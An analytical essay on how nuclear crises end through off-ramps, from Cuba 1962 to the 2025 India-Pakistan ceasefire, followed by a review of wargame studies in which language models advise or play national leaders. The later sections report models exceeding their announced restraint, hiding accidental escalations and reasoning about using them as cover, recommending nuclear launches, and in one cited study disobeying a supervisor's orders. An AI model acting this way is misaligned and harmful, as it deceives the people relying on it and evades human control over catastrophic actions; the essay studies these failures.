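| Who offered the way out | Kennedy and Khrushchev, by letter and through an envoy | Clinton, after Pakistan's prime minister asked for help | Both governments, through Swiss diplomats | US officials, then the two armies' operations chiefs |
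| What stayed secret at the time | The promise to remove American missiles from Turkey | Clinton's warning about Pakistani nuclear missiles | Iran's message that it would stop | Most of what Washington told each side |
| What each side could claim | US: the missiles left Cuba. USSR: Cuba was safe from invasion | India: Pakistan withdrew. Pakistan: Clinton would take an interest in Kashmir | US: it had killed a dangerous general. Iran: it had taken revenge | India: it had punished terrorism. Pakistan: it had restored deterrence |
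| How long it took | Six days from Kennedy's public announcement | About two months | Five days | Four days |

### Cuba: a promise that Khrushchev could not mention

On the evening of 27 October 1962, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador in Washington. He repeated the public offer that the United States would not invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles. He added that the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey would be gone within four or five months, but that Moscow must never describe their removal as part of a bargain. Khrushchev accepted the public terms the next day, and the last Jupiters left Turkey in April 1963.

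Keeping the deal over the missiles in Turkey secret protected President Kennedy, who would otherwise have had to explain to voters and NATO allies why he had traded away an ally's missiles under threat. But the secrecy hurt Khrushchev, who had publicly demanded the missiles' removal and then appeared to drop the demand. When his colleagues removed him in 1964, Cuba was one of their complaints.

Kennedy also had a reserve plan, which his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, revealed in 1987. If Khrushchev refused, an intermediary would ask the UN secretary-general to publicly propose the missile trade. Kennedy could then have accepted it as a request from the United Nations instead of a demand from Moscow.

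Hiding the trade also did longer-term harm. For years many Americans believed that Kennedy had won by firmness alone, which is a bad lesson to take into the next crisis. Robert Kennedy's memoir helped spread this belief, and in 1989 its editor, Theodore Sorensen, admitted that he had altered the text to conceal the deal.

### Kargil: just enough cover

In the spring of 1999, Pakistani soldiers occupied mountain posts near the town of Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. Pakistan said the men were independent fighters. American officials feared that India would attack across the line, and ThePrint reports that in May they began pressing for an end to the fighting.

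Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif came to Washington on 4 July, at his own request, according to Open's *Kargil and Clinton*. Bruce Riedel, a Clinton aide who attended their meeting, recalled that Sharif "wanted desperately" to withdraw "with some cover", Dawn reported. Riedel also said that Clinton told Sharif his own army had been preparing nuclear missiles. Pervez Musharraf, then army chief, later denied that Pakistan had usable nuclear weapons at the time.

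Clinton gave Sharif very little political cover. He resisted Sharif's plea to link the withdrawal to American mediation on Kashmir, according to Kashmir Times (2025), and promised only to take a personal interest in India and Pakistan resuming their own talks once Pakistan withdrew. India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, declined an invitation to join them. Clinton kept him informed, but White House sources told Open that there was "no give on the part of Delhi".

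The Kargil settlement shows that a mediator does not have to be neutral. Washington sided with India on the main question, but Sharif needed a way out, and only Clinton could offer one that looked important. Clinton's offer was enough to end the war, but it did not save Sharif. He and Musharraf blamed each other for Kargil, and Musharraf overthrew him that October.

### Iran: a missile attack and a fax

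On 3 January 2020 an American drone strike killed Qassem Soleimani, Iran's most powerful general. Within hours Washington sent an encrypted fax through the Swiss embassy in Tehran, urging Iran not to escalate. Iran's foreign minister first replied angrily, but later messages were calmer, according to The Times of Israel's *Swiss back channel helped defuse US-Iran tensions after Soleimani strike*.

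Five days after the killing, Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. It then used the Swiss channel to tell Washington that its retaliation would end there, according to Asia Business Daily's *US and Iran Reverse Crisis Through Secret Messages via Swiss Embassy*. Trump answered with economic sanctions. In public, Iran's supreme leader posted a doctored picture of Trump with slap marks on his face, while Trump wrote "All is well!"

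Iran's attack helped it back down by satisfying the demand for revenge, and Iran used the private message to assure Washington that it could safely let the matter drop. This was dangerous, because although nobody died at the bases, the Pentagon later diagnosed more than 100 troops with brain injuries, and a slightly different impact point might have made restraint politically impossible. Iranian air defences also shot down a Ukrainian airliner by mistake that night, killing all 176 people on board. The CSIS essay on off-ramps suggests that this tragedy helped end the crisis, so the fax was not the only reason it ended.

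A former Swiss ambassador who handled back-channel messages between Washington and Tehran argued in Fortune (2026) that they had repeatedly prevented worse escalation. But Crisis Group wrote in 2020 that the two countries had come to the brink of war three times and still had no effective channel. They could both be right, because a relay through a third country can carry "we will stop if you do" between leaders who have already decided to stop, but it's a poor way to work out a disagreement.

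### India and Pakistan: who arranged the ceasefire?

The fighting of May 2025 ended within hours of India's strikes on Nur Khan and other air bases. The Stimson Center has pieced together much of what happened on 10 May, given here in Indian time:

- **By 08:30.** Washington publishes a summary of a call between Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir. Rubio has offered American help in starting "constructive talks".
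- **09:15.** Pakistan's director-general of military operations calls his Indian counterpart on their hotline. Nobody picks up. Indian officials later explain that he was in meetings.
- **About 11:30.** Washington publishes a summary of a call between Rubio and India's foreign minister. An Indian journalist close to the government later reports that Rubio passed on Pakistan's willingness to stop, and that the minister wanted any proposal to come through the military line.
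- **13:15.** The two operations chiefs speak briefly.
- **15:30.** They speak again and agree on a ceasefire.
- **17:25.** Trump announces the ceasefire and credits American mediation.
- **About 18:00.** India announces the ceasefire without mentioning any wider agreement.

India insists that the ceasefire was bilateral and made at Pakistan's request, while Pakistan thanked Washington. The Wire concludes that the operations chiefs worked out the details themselves, but spoke because of a political process that Washington had pushed. This account is the most convincing, because operations chiefs can arrange a ceasefire only after political leaders have decided on one. Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* also credits leaders from China, Iran, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom with urging the two sides to stop.

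Both governments benefited from disagreeing about who arranged the ceasefire. India has opposed outside involvement in the Kashmir dispute since 1972, so it needed to credit a phone call from Pakistan. Pakistan, which has long wanted such involvement, needed to credit an American role. The Stimson Center thinks Rubio may have presented the proposal to Pakistan as India's. He could defend that description because India had said all along that it would stop if Pakistan did.

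Ignorance may also have helped. Pakistan seems to have agreed to stop before it could have known what its missiles had hit overnight, and its leaders may have believed they had done enough. India did not acknowledge losing aircraft until three weeks after the ceasefire.

*Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026), which draws on 30 interviews with Indian and Pakistani experts and former officials, finds no evidence that the victory stories were decisive in ending the fighting. But such stories can create what McClafferty calls a "commitment trap", in which a leader who has claimed victory feels obliged to match or outdo it in the next crisis. One interviewee expected the next confrontation to start from where the two countries had left off on 10 May.

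### Why Russia had little use for an off-ramp

All four settlements depended on both governments wanting the danger to end, but Russia has found the danger useful in its war against Ukraine. When Putin began the full-scale invasion in February 2022, he warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen, and days later he ordered his nuclear forces onto higher alert. Prominent Russians outside the government later called for nuclear strikes in terms that went well beyond official doctrine. CSIS interprets the contradictory statements as an attempt to manipulate how much risk Ukraine and the NATO countries perceived.

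If fear of nuclear war makes NATO hold back weapons or troops, Russia loses an advantage when that fear eases. The risk therefore adds to *W*, what Moscow expects from carrying on, and Moscow may reject even a generous settlement. In March 2025, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. Putin said he liked the idea but attached conditions, including an end to Western arms deliveries, that would have weakened Ukraine during the pause. Russian state media could have presented almost any outcome as a victory, so he did not need help saving face.

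Nuclear threats brought Russia limited gains. NATO sent no combat units, but its members later supplied tanks, long-range missiles and fighter aircraft that they had at first refused to send. In autumn 2022, Russian officials claimed that Ukraine was planning to use a radioactive "dirty bomb". That autumn, the CIA director met his Russian counterpart to warn against using nuclear weapons, and Xi Jinping publicly opposed nuclear threats. Russian leaders then softened their language. Outsiders still don't know whether the warnings stopped Russia from using nuclear weapons or whether it had never planned to use them.

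Opponents of such a government first have to make the risk less useful to it, by continuing to do what its threats were meant to prevent and by getting its partners to object. But CSIS points out that too much pressure could convince Putin that he is cornered and has to escalate. An off-ramp offered alongside the pressure is therefore a precaution. It may go unused for years, but it has to be available if the government's calculation changes.

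### Fake surrenders and fake victories

AI can interfere with the part of a settlement that each leader shows the public. Neog reports in *A Live-Streamed Crisis* that during the May 2025 crisis, people circulated fabricated videos of Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi and his foreign minister apologising to Pakistan, and a fabricated audio clip of Pakistani Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif conceding defeat.

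The most detailed early survey, *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (Khan, Raj and Khan, 2025), draws on 1,200 posts collected from several platforms. One AI-generated picture, of a stadium in Rawalpindi supposedly ruined by Indian strikes, had 9.6 million views on X. A fake video showed Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter jets, and another fake image showed Modi directing Pakistan's army chief to sign the ceasefire. Only 73 of the 437 X posts the researchers examined carried one of the platform's user-written corrections.

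Most of the false material was made without AI. Old or unrelated footage was the most common kind in both countries, and video game clips also drew millions of views. Indian television channels broadcast many of the falsehoods, including claims of a coup in Pakistan and the capture of Islamabad, which gave them more authority than a social media account could.

Khan, Raj and Khan write that the disinformation fed escalation, but they did not measure this. *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a later and broader study that tracked the false stories until December 2025, does not measure their effect on public opinion. No public evidence shows that a fake changed either government's decisions, and both agreed to stop fighting while the fakes were still spreading.

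In theory, fakes could make it either harder or easier for leaders to back down. A fake apology can undermine a settlement by making the public think its leader has surrendered. A fake victory may make stopping easier, because the public believes it has won. The News Minute's *Deepfakes, voice clones and AI images amplified disinformation on India-Pak conflict* quotes a researcher who thought the Indian material was meant to create a sense of triumph. But people who believe their navy has destroyed Karachi's port may also ask why it stopped there. After India's foreign secretary announced the ceasefire, he received so much online abuse that he restricted access to his X account.

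Governments can prepare for fake apologies more easily than for fake victories, because few will rush to correct a false report that they are winning. To guard against fake apologies, two governments could agree to publish the text of any settlement on both official sites at the same time, so that journalists can check videos against it.

### Does faster fighting leave mediators enough time?

The clearest recent test is the American and Israeli war with Iran in 2026, in which AI helped the attackers hit hundreds of targets a day. Pakistan still brokered a two-week truce, announced in Washington on 7 April. Trump called off strikes on Iranian civilian infrastructure 90 minutes before his own deadline, according to Al Majalla's *Behind the truce* (2026). He had rejected an earlier Pakistani proposal, and Munir made a "flurry of calls" to American leaders in the final day, according to Fair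 Observer.

A fast campaign can still leave time for mediators. In this case they had until Trump's deadline, which he could move, and the speed of the targeting software had little effect on how long that gave them. Dawn's *How we got here* describes Pakistan's method as buying time and preserving enough ambiguity to keep everyone involved. The truce was easier to reach than a settlement, and talks in Islamabad on 11 and 12 April ended without a final agreement.

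A mediator would have much less chance of success when the movement of weapons sets the deadline. Belmark's general wants to attack by 02:45 because Arvania's launchers will then move out of sight, and no foreign minister can postpone their move. If AI makes such brief opportunities more common by finding mobile launchers, it will leave less time for mediation in the crises where mediation matters most. This inference is reasonable, but no crisis has yet tested it.

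Two rivals could prepare for mediation in peacetime. They could agree on a country to call first, give it the names of officials who can answer at night, and leave it a one-page ceasefire text with blanks for the time and place. India might refuse even this, because it would amount to accepting a mediator.

### Can a concession stay secret?

In the 1962 crisis, Kennedy concealed the link between removing the Jupiter missiles from Turkey and the Soviet withdrawal from Cuba, but the removal itself was no secret. Today commercial satellites could photograph the empty launch sites, and software could search for other events that might explain them. The results might well point to a deal but could not prove one, and governments have survived years of well-founded suspicion.

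Insiders remain the greater threat to secrecy. American officials told reporters about the fax to Iran through the Swiss within about a week of sending it, and in May 2025 Trump announced Washington's role less than two hours after the Indian and Pakistani operations chiefs had agreed to stop fighting. Neither disclosure restarted the fighting, because both sides had already stopped, so the secret had to last for only a few days.

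A promise that takes months to carry out, like the one to remove the Jupiter missiles, is more vulnerable to leaks. If it leaks before it is fulfilled, the leader who made it may have to break it to survive politically. Private concessions may therefore have to become smaller and quicker, or come with an innocent public explanation prepared in advance. Removing the Jupiters had such an explanation, since they were obsolete and American submarines in the Mediterranean could take over their role.

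Faster analysis could also remove some of the uncertainty that helps leaders back down. If Pakistan's leaders had received an accurate AI assessment at dawn on 10 May showing that their missiles had done almost no damage, they might have felt obliged to fire again, or they might equally have decided that further attacks were pointless. Either way, a settlement that lets both sides claim success is harder to reach when both publics can see the same reliable account of the damage.

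### Could AI help find the terms?

Computers have helped negotiators before. In the talks that produced the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, delegates disagreed about what companies should pay to mine the deep seabed. A computer model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed them how different fees would affect a mine's profits, and several changed their positions. They had months to question the model and were not negotiating during a military conflict.

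In a 2024 experiment published in *Science*, Michael Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked small groups of British people for their opinions on divisive public questions, then had a language model draft statements meant to win the whole group's support. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. This shows that a model can draft language acceptable to people who disagree, at least when they answer honestly and have little to lose.

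Applying this to a nuclear crisis is conjecture. In principle, software could search thousands of combinations of concessions for one that both leaders prefer to fighting, the kind of deal Kennedy and Khrushchev reached without software. But the search would require the minimum terms each leader would accept, which leaders hide even from their own ministers. A system that held this information would be a prime target for enemy intelligence services. Without it, the software could only estimate those terms from public statements, which in a crisis are mostly bluster.

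Checking the wording of a settlement is a more modest task and looks achievable now. On 10 May 2025, Rubio announced that India and Pakistan would begin talks on "a broad set of issues at a neutral site". India denied it almost immediately. The denial may have been part of the arrangement. If it was not, a program comparing the draft with fifty years of Indian statements would have flagged the phrase in seconds, and an official on the India desk would also have caught it if shown the draft before the announcement.

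## Do AI models take off-ramps when they are offered?

A leader could use AI for a small job, such as checking the wording of a ceasefire, or ask it whether to accept the ceasefire at all. If Belmark's president asked at 02:40, the advice might depend on whether the model treated stopping as a success or a defeat. Researchers have begun to study such choices by having language models play national leaders in invented crises. In the most detailed study, no model ever made a concession, although the rules gave the models little reason to. Models have backed away from war under different rules.

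### Early games between language models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera, Jacquelyn Schneider and four colleagues, tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. In each simulation, one model played all eight countries in an imaginary world for 14 days. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated to some degree, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only model not trained with human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give the kind they prefer.

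Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a game about a crisis between the United States and China. The game had no nuclear options. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario shifted their choices.

### Three models and 21 crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate game at King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One, Alpha, had more nuclear warheads (1,944 to 347), and the other, Beta, had more army divisions (140 to 16).

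Each turn had three steps:

1. The model assessed the situation, its own judgement and its opponent's credibility.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It announced what it intended to do and separately chose what it would do. The two did not have to match.

Each side committed to its choice before seeing the other's. They chose from 30 actions adapted from Kahn's ladder. The first eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. Next came "Return to Start Line", which sent all forces back to their pre-crisis positions, then 11 kinds of diplomatic, economic and conventional pressure, and finally ten nuclear steps. Payne gave each action a value between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions.

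The side that acted more forcefully gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side won by taking a five-point lead. Otherwise, the game ended when one side surrendered, both launched all-out nuclear attacks, or the turns ran out.

Models often did more than they had announced. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at higher levels it exceeded them in 60% to 70% of its choices. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time overall. An opponent would therefore have had good reason to doubt either model's promises of restraint in a nuclear crisis.

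### No concessions in 329 turns

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any of them took was "Return to Start Line", which they chose 45 times (6.9% of all choices). Payne calls this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may have left models able to escalate but not to give in, or that they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

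A third possible explanation is that the game's rules discouraged concessions. A player who made one would normally lose territory, because the other side's action was almost certain to be stronger. One of the eight concessions included proposing a ceasefire, but an agreed ceasefire would not have ended the game or counted as a success for either side. Each concession was also one-sided, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev each gave something up. The prompts added to the pressure not to concede. In one scenario, three allies had warned that they would reconsider their alliances if the player backed down.

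The models refused to make one-sided concessions in a contest scored by territory. Nobody offered them an off-ramp that both sides could take. People might have refused these concessions too, but Payne had no human players for comparison.

The models showed restraint in some games. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario, neither side went further in all 40 turns than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. In another scenario, Claude received intelligence that its enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack. It first returned its forces to the start line, reasoning that the intelligence was too uncertain to act on, much as Petrov doubted his warning system. Gemini responded by de-escalating. Claude then gradually increased the pressure and won, so the pause gave it an advantage but did not resolve the crisis.

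### What a deadline changed

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from the 40-turn maximum. The other twelve ended after 12 to 20 turns, and whichever side then held more territory won. Payne found that a deadline changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than any other model's. GPT-5.2 crossed what he calls the tactical nuclear threshold once in the six times it played a side without a deadline, and in all eight games with one. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one.

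In one game, two sides competed for mineral deposits, and whoever held more territory after turn 15 would win them all. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", made a limited nuclear strike and won. In another game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier threat, and Claude took this as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened to attack major cities and won.

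The deadlines came with different stories, so their effect is hard to isolate. The first-strike prompt told players that they faced certain destruction unless they acted first, and that success required nuclear action. Another prompt said that all options "must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. Payne acknowledges this problem but notes that GPT-5.2 changed in the same way across scenarios. The mineral contest is the best evidence, because its prompt did not mention nuclear weapons and GPT-5.2 still crossed the threshold in both games. Running the same story with and without a deadline would be a cleaner test.

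Belmark's general has set such a deadline by saying that the attack on Arvania's launchers must begin by 02:45. A staff officer might type that into an advisory program without considering that it could change the recommendation. The deadline may be real, and the president should know about it. But the officer could ask twice, once with the deadline and once without, and tell the president if the recommendation changes.

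### Accidents that nobody admitted

Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a more escalatory one, up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. These accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns in all.

Two of these accidents led to all-out nuclear war. In one, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning, and in the other it had chosen several strikes on military targets, which it described as "strictly limited". The simulation turned both into attacks on the enemy's capital and population centres. Gemini was the only model that deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, on the fourth turn of a first-strike game.

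The prompts invited models to consider telling the other side about an accident, but none did. GPT-5.2 reasoned that one of its accidents had created a "madman" window, because the opponent might now think it was willing to escalate unpredictably. Claude reasoned that an accident could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move. Payne also found that models interpreted their opponents' accidents as aggression or signs of bad character.

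This may be the most worrying result for anyone hoping that AI could help keep a crisis under control. Explaining an accident takes little effort and can stop a war, but only the side that had the accident can do it. If Arvania's officers discovered their mistake about Cape Hallam and asked such a model what to do, it might advise them to say nothing and benefit from Belmark's fear.

Again, the game may have encouraged this. Models had often misled each other, so an opponent had little reason to believe an explanation, and a player competing for territory could gain from looking dangerous. Payne's models could make statements but could not back them up with a visible gesture, such as recalling drones from one area. Future games could allow such gestures to test whether models would then admit an accident.

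### Two figures that need correcting

Reports of the study often say models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Payne's results section gives 95% as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts or threats, and describes crossing the tactical threshold as less common. A later section of the study gives the same figure for tactical nuclear use. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) includes both versions.

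The results for each model allow a partial check of the popular 95% figure. Each model played 14 times, counting its game against itself twice. Claude crossed the tactical threshold in 12 of its 14 plays, Gemini in 11 and GPT-5.2 in 9. These 32 crossings could have happened in as few as 16 of the 21 games, if both players crossed in each, and in at most 20, because neither side crossed when GPT-5.2 played itself. The share of games with a crossing was therefore between 76% and 95%, so the popular figure is possible but is the highest the data allow.

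Even this may overstate nuclear use, because Payne's category covers every action with a value of 450 or more, including a threat against major cities (850) and a final warning (950), neither of which fires a weapon. Three strategic threats described in an appendix did not have the full territorial effect of nuclear war, which under the rules means that nobody had yet used a nuclear weapon in those games. Models clearly used nuclear weapons often, but it would be safer not to give a percentage.

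The second figure, how often opponents de-escalated after a nuclear strike, has been reported as both 25% and 18%. The 25% covers responses to 268 nuclear-level actions, many of them only signals or threats. The 18% covers actions at the tactical threshold or above, which is closer to what people usually mean by a nuclear strike. But an appendix table for that threshold lists 4 cases out of 28, or 14%. Five out of 28 would be 18%, so the 14% and 18% may differ by a single case. Opponents seldom backed down after a strike, but there were too few strikes to conclude more.

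### Games in which models found a way out

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected their game to end in nuclear war because games in earlier studies had. In the game, a long-standing border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, had turned into a military crisis. The AI players wrote their own moves instead of picking them from a list, and at first they also set their own goals. They avoided war, although they staged some nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players found off-ramps again, this time without demonstrations.

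In the third version, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the goals players are given, not from the models' dispositions. They quote Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who had attributed escalation to the training data, which they think contains far more writing about coercion and nuclear threats than about de-escalation.

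League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also changed two things that Payne had kept fixed, the goals and the list of moves, and they say they do not know which mattered. Still, their results are the most direct evidence that models can find an off-ramp without being offered one. They also show that models may stop looking for one when given an instruction as ordinary as "Resolve the dispute on our terms", which a government could easily give its planners.

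### One model, three different pictures

Three studies have tested GPT-5.2, and they disagree about how readily it uses nuclear weapons.

Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 151 scenarios written by specialists, 76 of them about escalation. Each model played an adviser to a real nuclear-armed country and chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Models chose a nuclear option in 8% to 23% of their answers on escalation, and almost all of these were threats. Every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. But the models were inconsistent. For 24% of the escalation prompts, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

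*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models a much harsher test. Each model advised Alpha, the only country with nuclear weapons, on the last move of a ten-round contest with Beta. A nuclear launch would destroy Beta, win the game and bring no retaliation. The prompt said that Alpha's leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians or ethics. In one version, Alpha was already far enough ahead to win without launching, but GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in every English run.

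| Test | What GPT-5.2 faced | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One question about advising a real country, with no winner | Less than 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Up to 40 turns against a model | 1 of 6 places in games |
| Payne, deadline | 12 to 20 turns, with victory for the side holding more territory | 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent | One move, with certain victory and no retaliation | 93% to 100% of answers |

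The rows for Payne use his broad category, which includes some threats. They also count games, while the others count single answers, and a long game offers more chances to escalate. If a model chose nuclear use in 2% of decisions, and each decision was independent, the chance that it would do so at least once in 20 turns would be

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

That is well below the eight out of eight in games with a deadline, so the number of turns cannot explain the whole difference. The situation and the rules must also have changed the choices, so a headline that GPT-5.2 "uses" or "avoids" nuclear weapons describes only how it behaved in one test.

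### Goals, training or language?

The deadline games and Red's new instruction suggest that goals matter, but models also evidently differ in how much reason they need to launch. In Touchent's test, every model had the same goal. When Alpha was sure to win without a launch, GPT-5.2 launched in every English-language run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. When a launch was the only way to win, Opus recommended one in 90% of runs.

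Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 showed restraint in games without a deadline because training with human feedback gave it a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat can overcome. This explanation fits the behaviour of GPT-4-Base in 2024, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it. Alarming words alone seem to have less effect than the prospect of defeat. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising the option of a strategic nuclear strike, GPT-5.2 chose nuclear options only 4.2 percentage points more often.

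Touchent also found that switching languages could change a model's decision. In the version that Alpha was sure to win, Sonnet's launch rate fell from 40% in English to zero in Japanese, and Gemini Pro 3.1's fell from 53% to 13%. Touchent then kept the prompt in English but told Sonnet which language to reason in. Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and in 37% when reasoning in Japanese. When reasoning in Japanese, it often mentioned moral objections to killing millions of people, which the prompt had left out.

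The goal was the same in both languages, so this result supports Panda and Reddie's view that a model's training text affects its choices. However, language is a poor basis for a safeguard, because four of the nine models launched in at least 83% of runs regardless of language or version. Two allies asking the same model about the same crisis in different languages might also get opposite advice without knowing why.

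### Can a prompt make a model more cautious?

Elbaum and Panter think the alarm about escalating models is premature, because users can reduce the escalation themselves. They repeated the 2024 game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and scored each country's actions from −2 for a peaceful step to 60 for a nuclear attack. The average escalation score was 6.37 in the unmodified game. When they told the model to write private thoughts about "de-escalation strategies to reduce risk" before acting, the average fell to 2.76. A similar instruction to balance goals against risks lowered the average to 4.61, while a short summary of research on escalation made little difference.

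Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Lowering it from 1 to almost 0 reduced the average score to 3.33.

The de-escalation prompt is easy to test, so an armed force that uses language models for planning has little reason not to try it. But the evidence for it is narrow. Elbaum and Panter used one model and one starting scenario, in which no invasion or cyberattack had taken place, and ran each version ten times. Nuclear actions fell to zero with the prompt, but there had been only about six across the ten original runs. Tension still rose during the game, reaching 6.5 on the last day with the prompt and 11.1 without it.

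They did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, which matters because restraint can encourage an opponent to push harder. In Payne's games without a deadline, opponents learned that GPT-5.2 would hold back, and GPT-5.2 lost every game. A president might accept some losses to avoid a nuclear war, but would want to know if the AI adviser's instructions made it concede whenever the other side pushed.

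A lower temperature also makes answers more alike, so asking the same question several times would reveal less about how uncertain a recommendation is. Consistent answers may still be unsafe. In Jensen and colleagues' test, Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

Models may also not follow instructions in a prompt. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which some of the 12 models tested disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched simulated nuclear strikes. Better reasoning ability did not remove the problem, so an automated firebreak outside the model would still be needed.

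### Real countries and newer models

Most of these games used invented countries, which keeps out some assumptions about real ones. But a government would ask about real countries, and naming them changes the models' answers. In Jensen and colleagues' test, models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% when advising Pakistan and 10% when advising the United States, although the scenarios were otherwise identical. Some of these differences may be sensible, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use and China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first. But a model that repeats a country's declared policy could still give that country's leaders bad advice in a crisis, or lead its enemies to expect a strike that will not happen.

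The tests also go out of date quickly, and Payne expected newer versions to replace his three models soon. The most recent test of newer models, which included Claude Sonnet 5.5, is an informal one in a November blog post, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026). In one scenario, an enemy missile battery was about to kill 1,000 civilians on the model's side, and destroying it would kill 1,000 civilians on the enemy's side. Sonnet 5.5 attacked in 21 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were from a fictional country, in 27 when they were Chinese and in none when they were American. When it led the United States, it attacked China in 10 of 12 runs, but when it led China, it never attacked the United States.

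The pattern did not appear in Opus 5.5, from the same company, and was weaker in Haiku 5.5. The scenario involved no nuclear weapons and gave the player no chance to negotiate, so it provides little evidence about off-ramps. It does give a reason to distrust results from fictional countries, since a reassuring score for advice to Arvania would not show how the same model would advise Beijing or Washington.

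### What could this mean for a real leader?

A president who consults a model will usually have a staff, other sources and the power to ignore its advice. None of these tests measured whether a model's recommendation changes what an official decides. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying this in future research and collecting experts' answers to the same scenarios. Without those answers, we can't tell whether a model that threatens nuclear force in 20% of cases is more dangerous than the people it would advise.

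The tests' fixed answer choices also excluded some of the most useful advice. Jensen and colleagues gave models no option to negotiate on conditions, send a private signal or ask for more information. When they reran some prompts with "None of the above" as an extra choice, models took it in 14 of 24 arms control answers and 12 of 64 escalation answers. All 14 of those arms control answers proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Across all the subjects, specialists could match most of the alternatives to an existing option, so the fixed choices had not badly distorted the results. But the omission matters for off-ramps, because almost every one that has worked was a conditional offer, such as "we will stop if you do."

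Matlin (2026), in *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, argues that no wargame using language models should inform military planning or crisis response without a safety case, meaning evidence that others can audit. One danger Matlin lists is "escalation-through-adjudication". In many games a language model also decides the results of each move, so a crisis may worsen because of how the model describes events rather than what any player chose. The 2024 game that Elbaum and Panter copied used a model in this way. Payne calculated results by fixed rules, which avoids the problem but makes the scoring more important. Matlin would use open-ended wargames to expose failures in AI advisers, which seems the right use for the present evidence. That evidence can show that a model sometimes gives dangerous advice, but not how often it would do so in a real crisis.

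A better test of off-ramps would give a model a specific offer, such as the terms that Robert Kennedy took to the Soviet ambassador in 1962 or a draft like the ceasefire of May 2025, and let it accept, refuse or propose changes. Researchers could vary the deadline, the political damage from accepting, and the evidence that the other side was stopping too. A useful AI adviser should become more willing to settle as that evidence improves, and should notice when an offer is a trick to gain time.

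Governments would need to run such a test on the exact system their staff use, including its standing instructions. The 93% figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 came from an English prompt with an added instruction to do all its analysis in English. Without that instruction, the model launched in 40% of runs.
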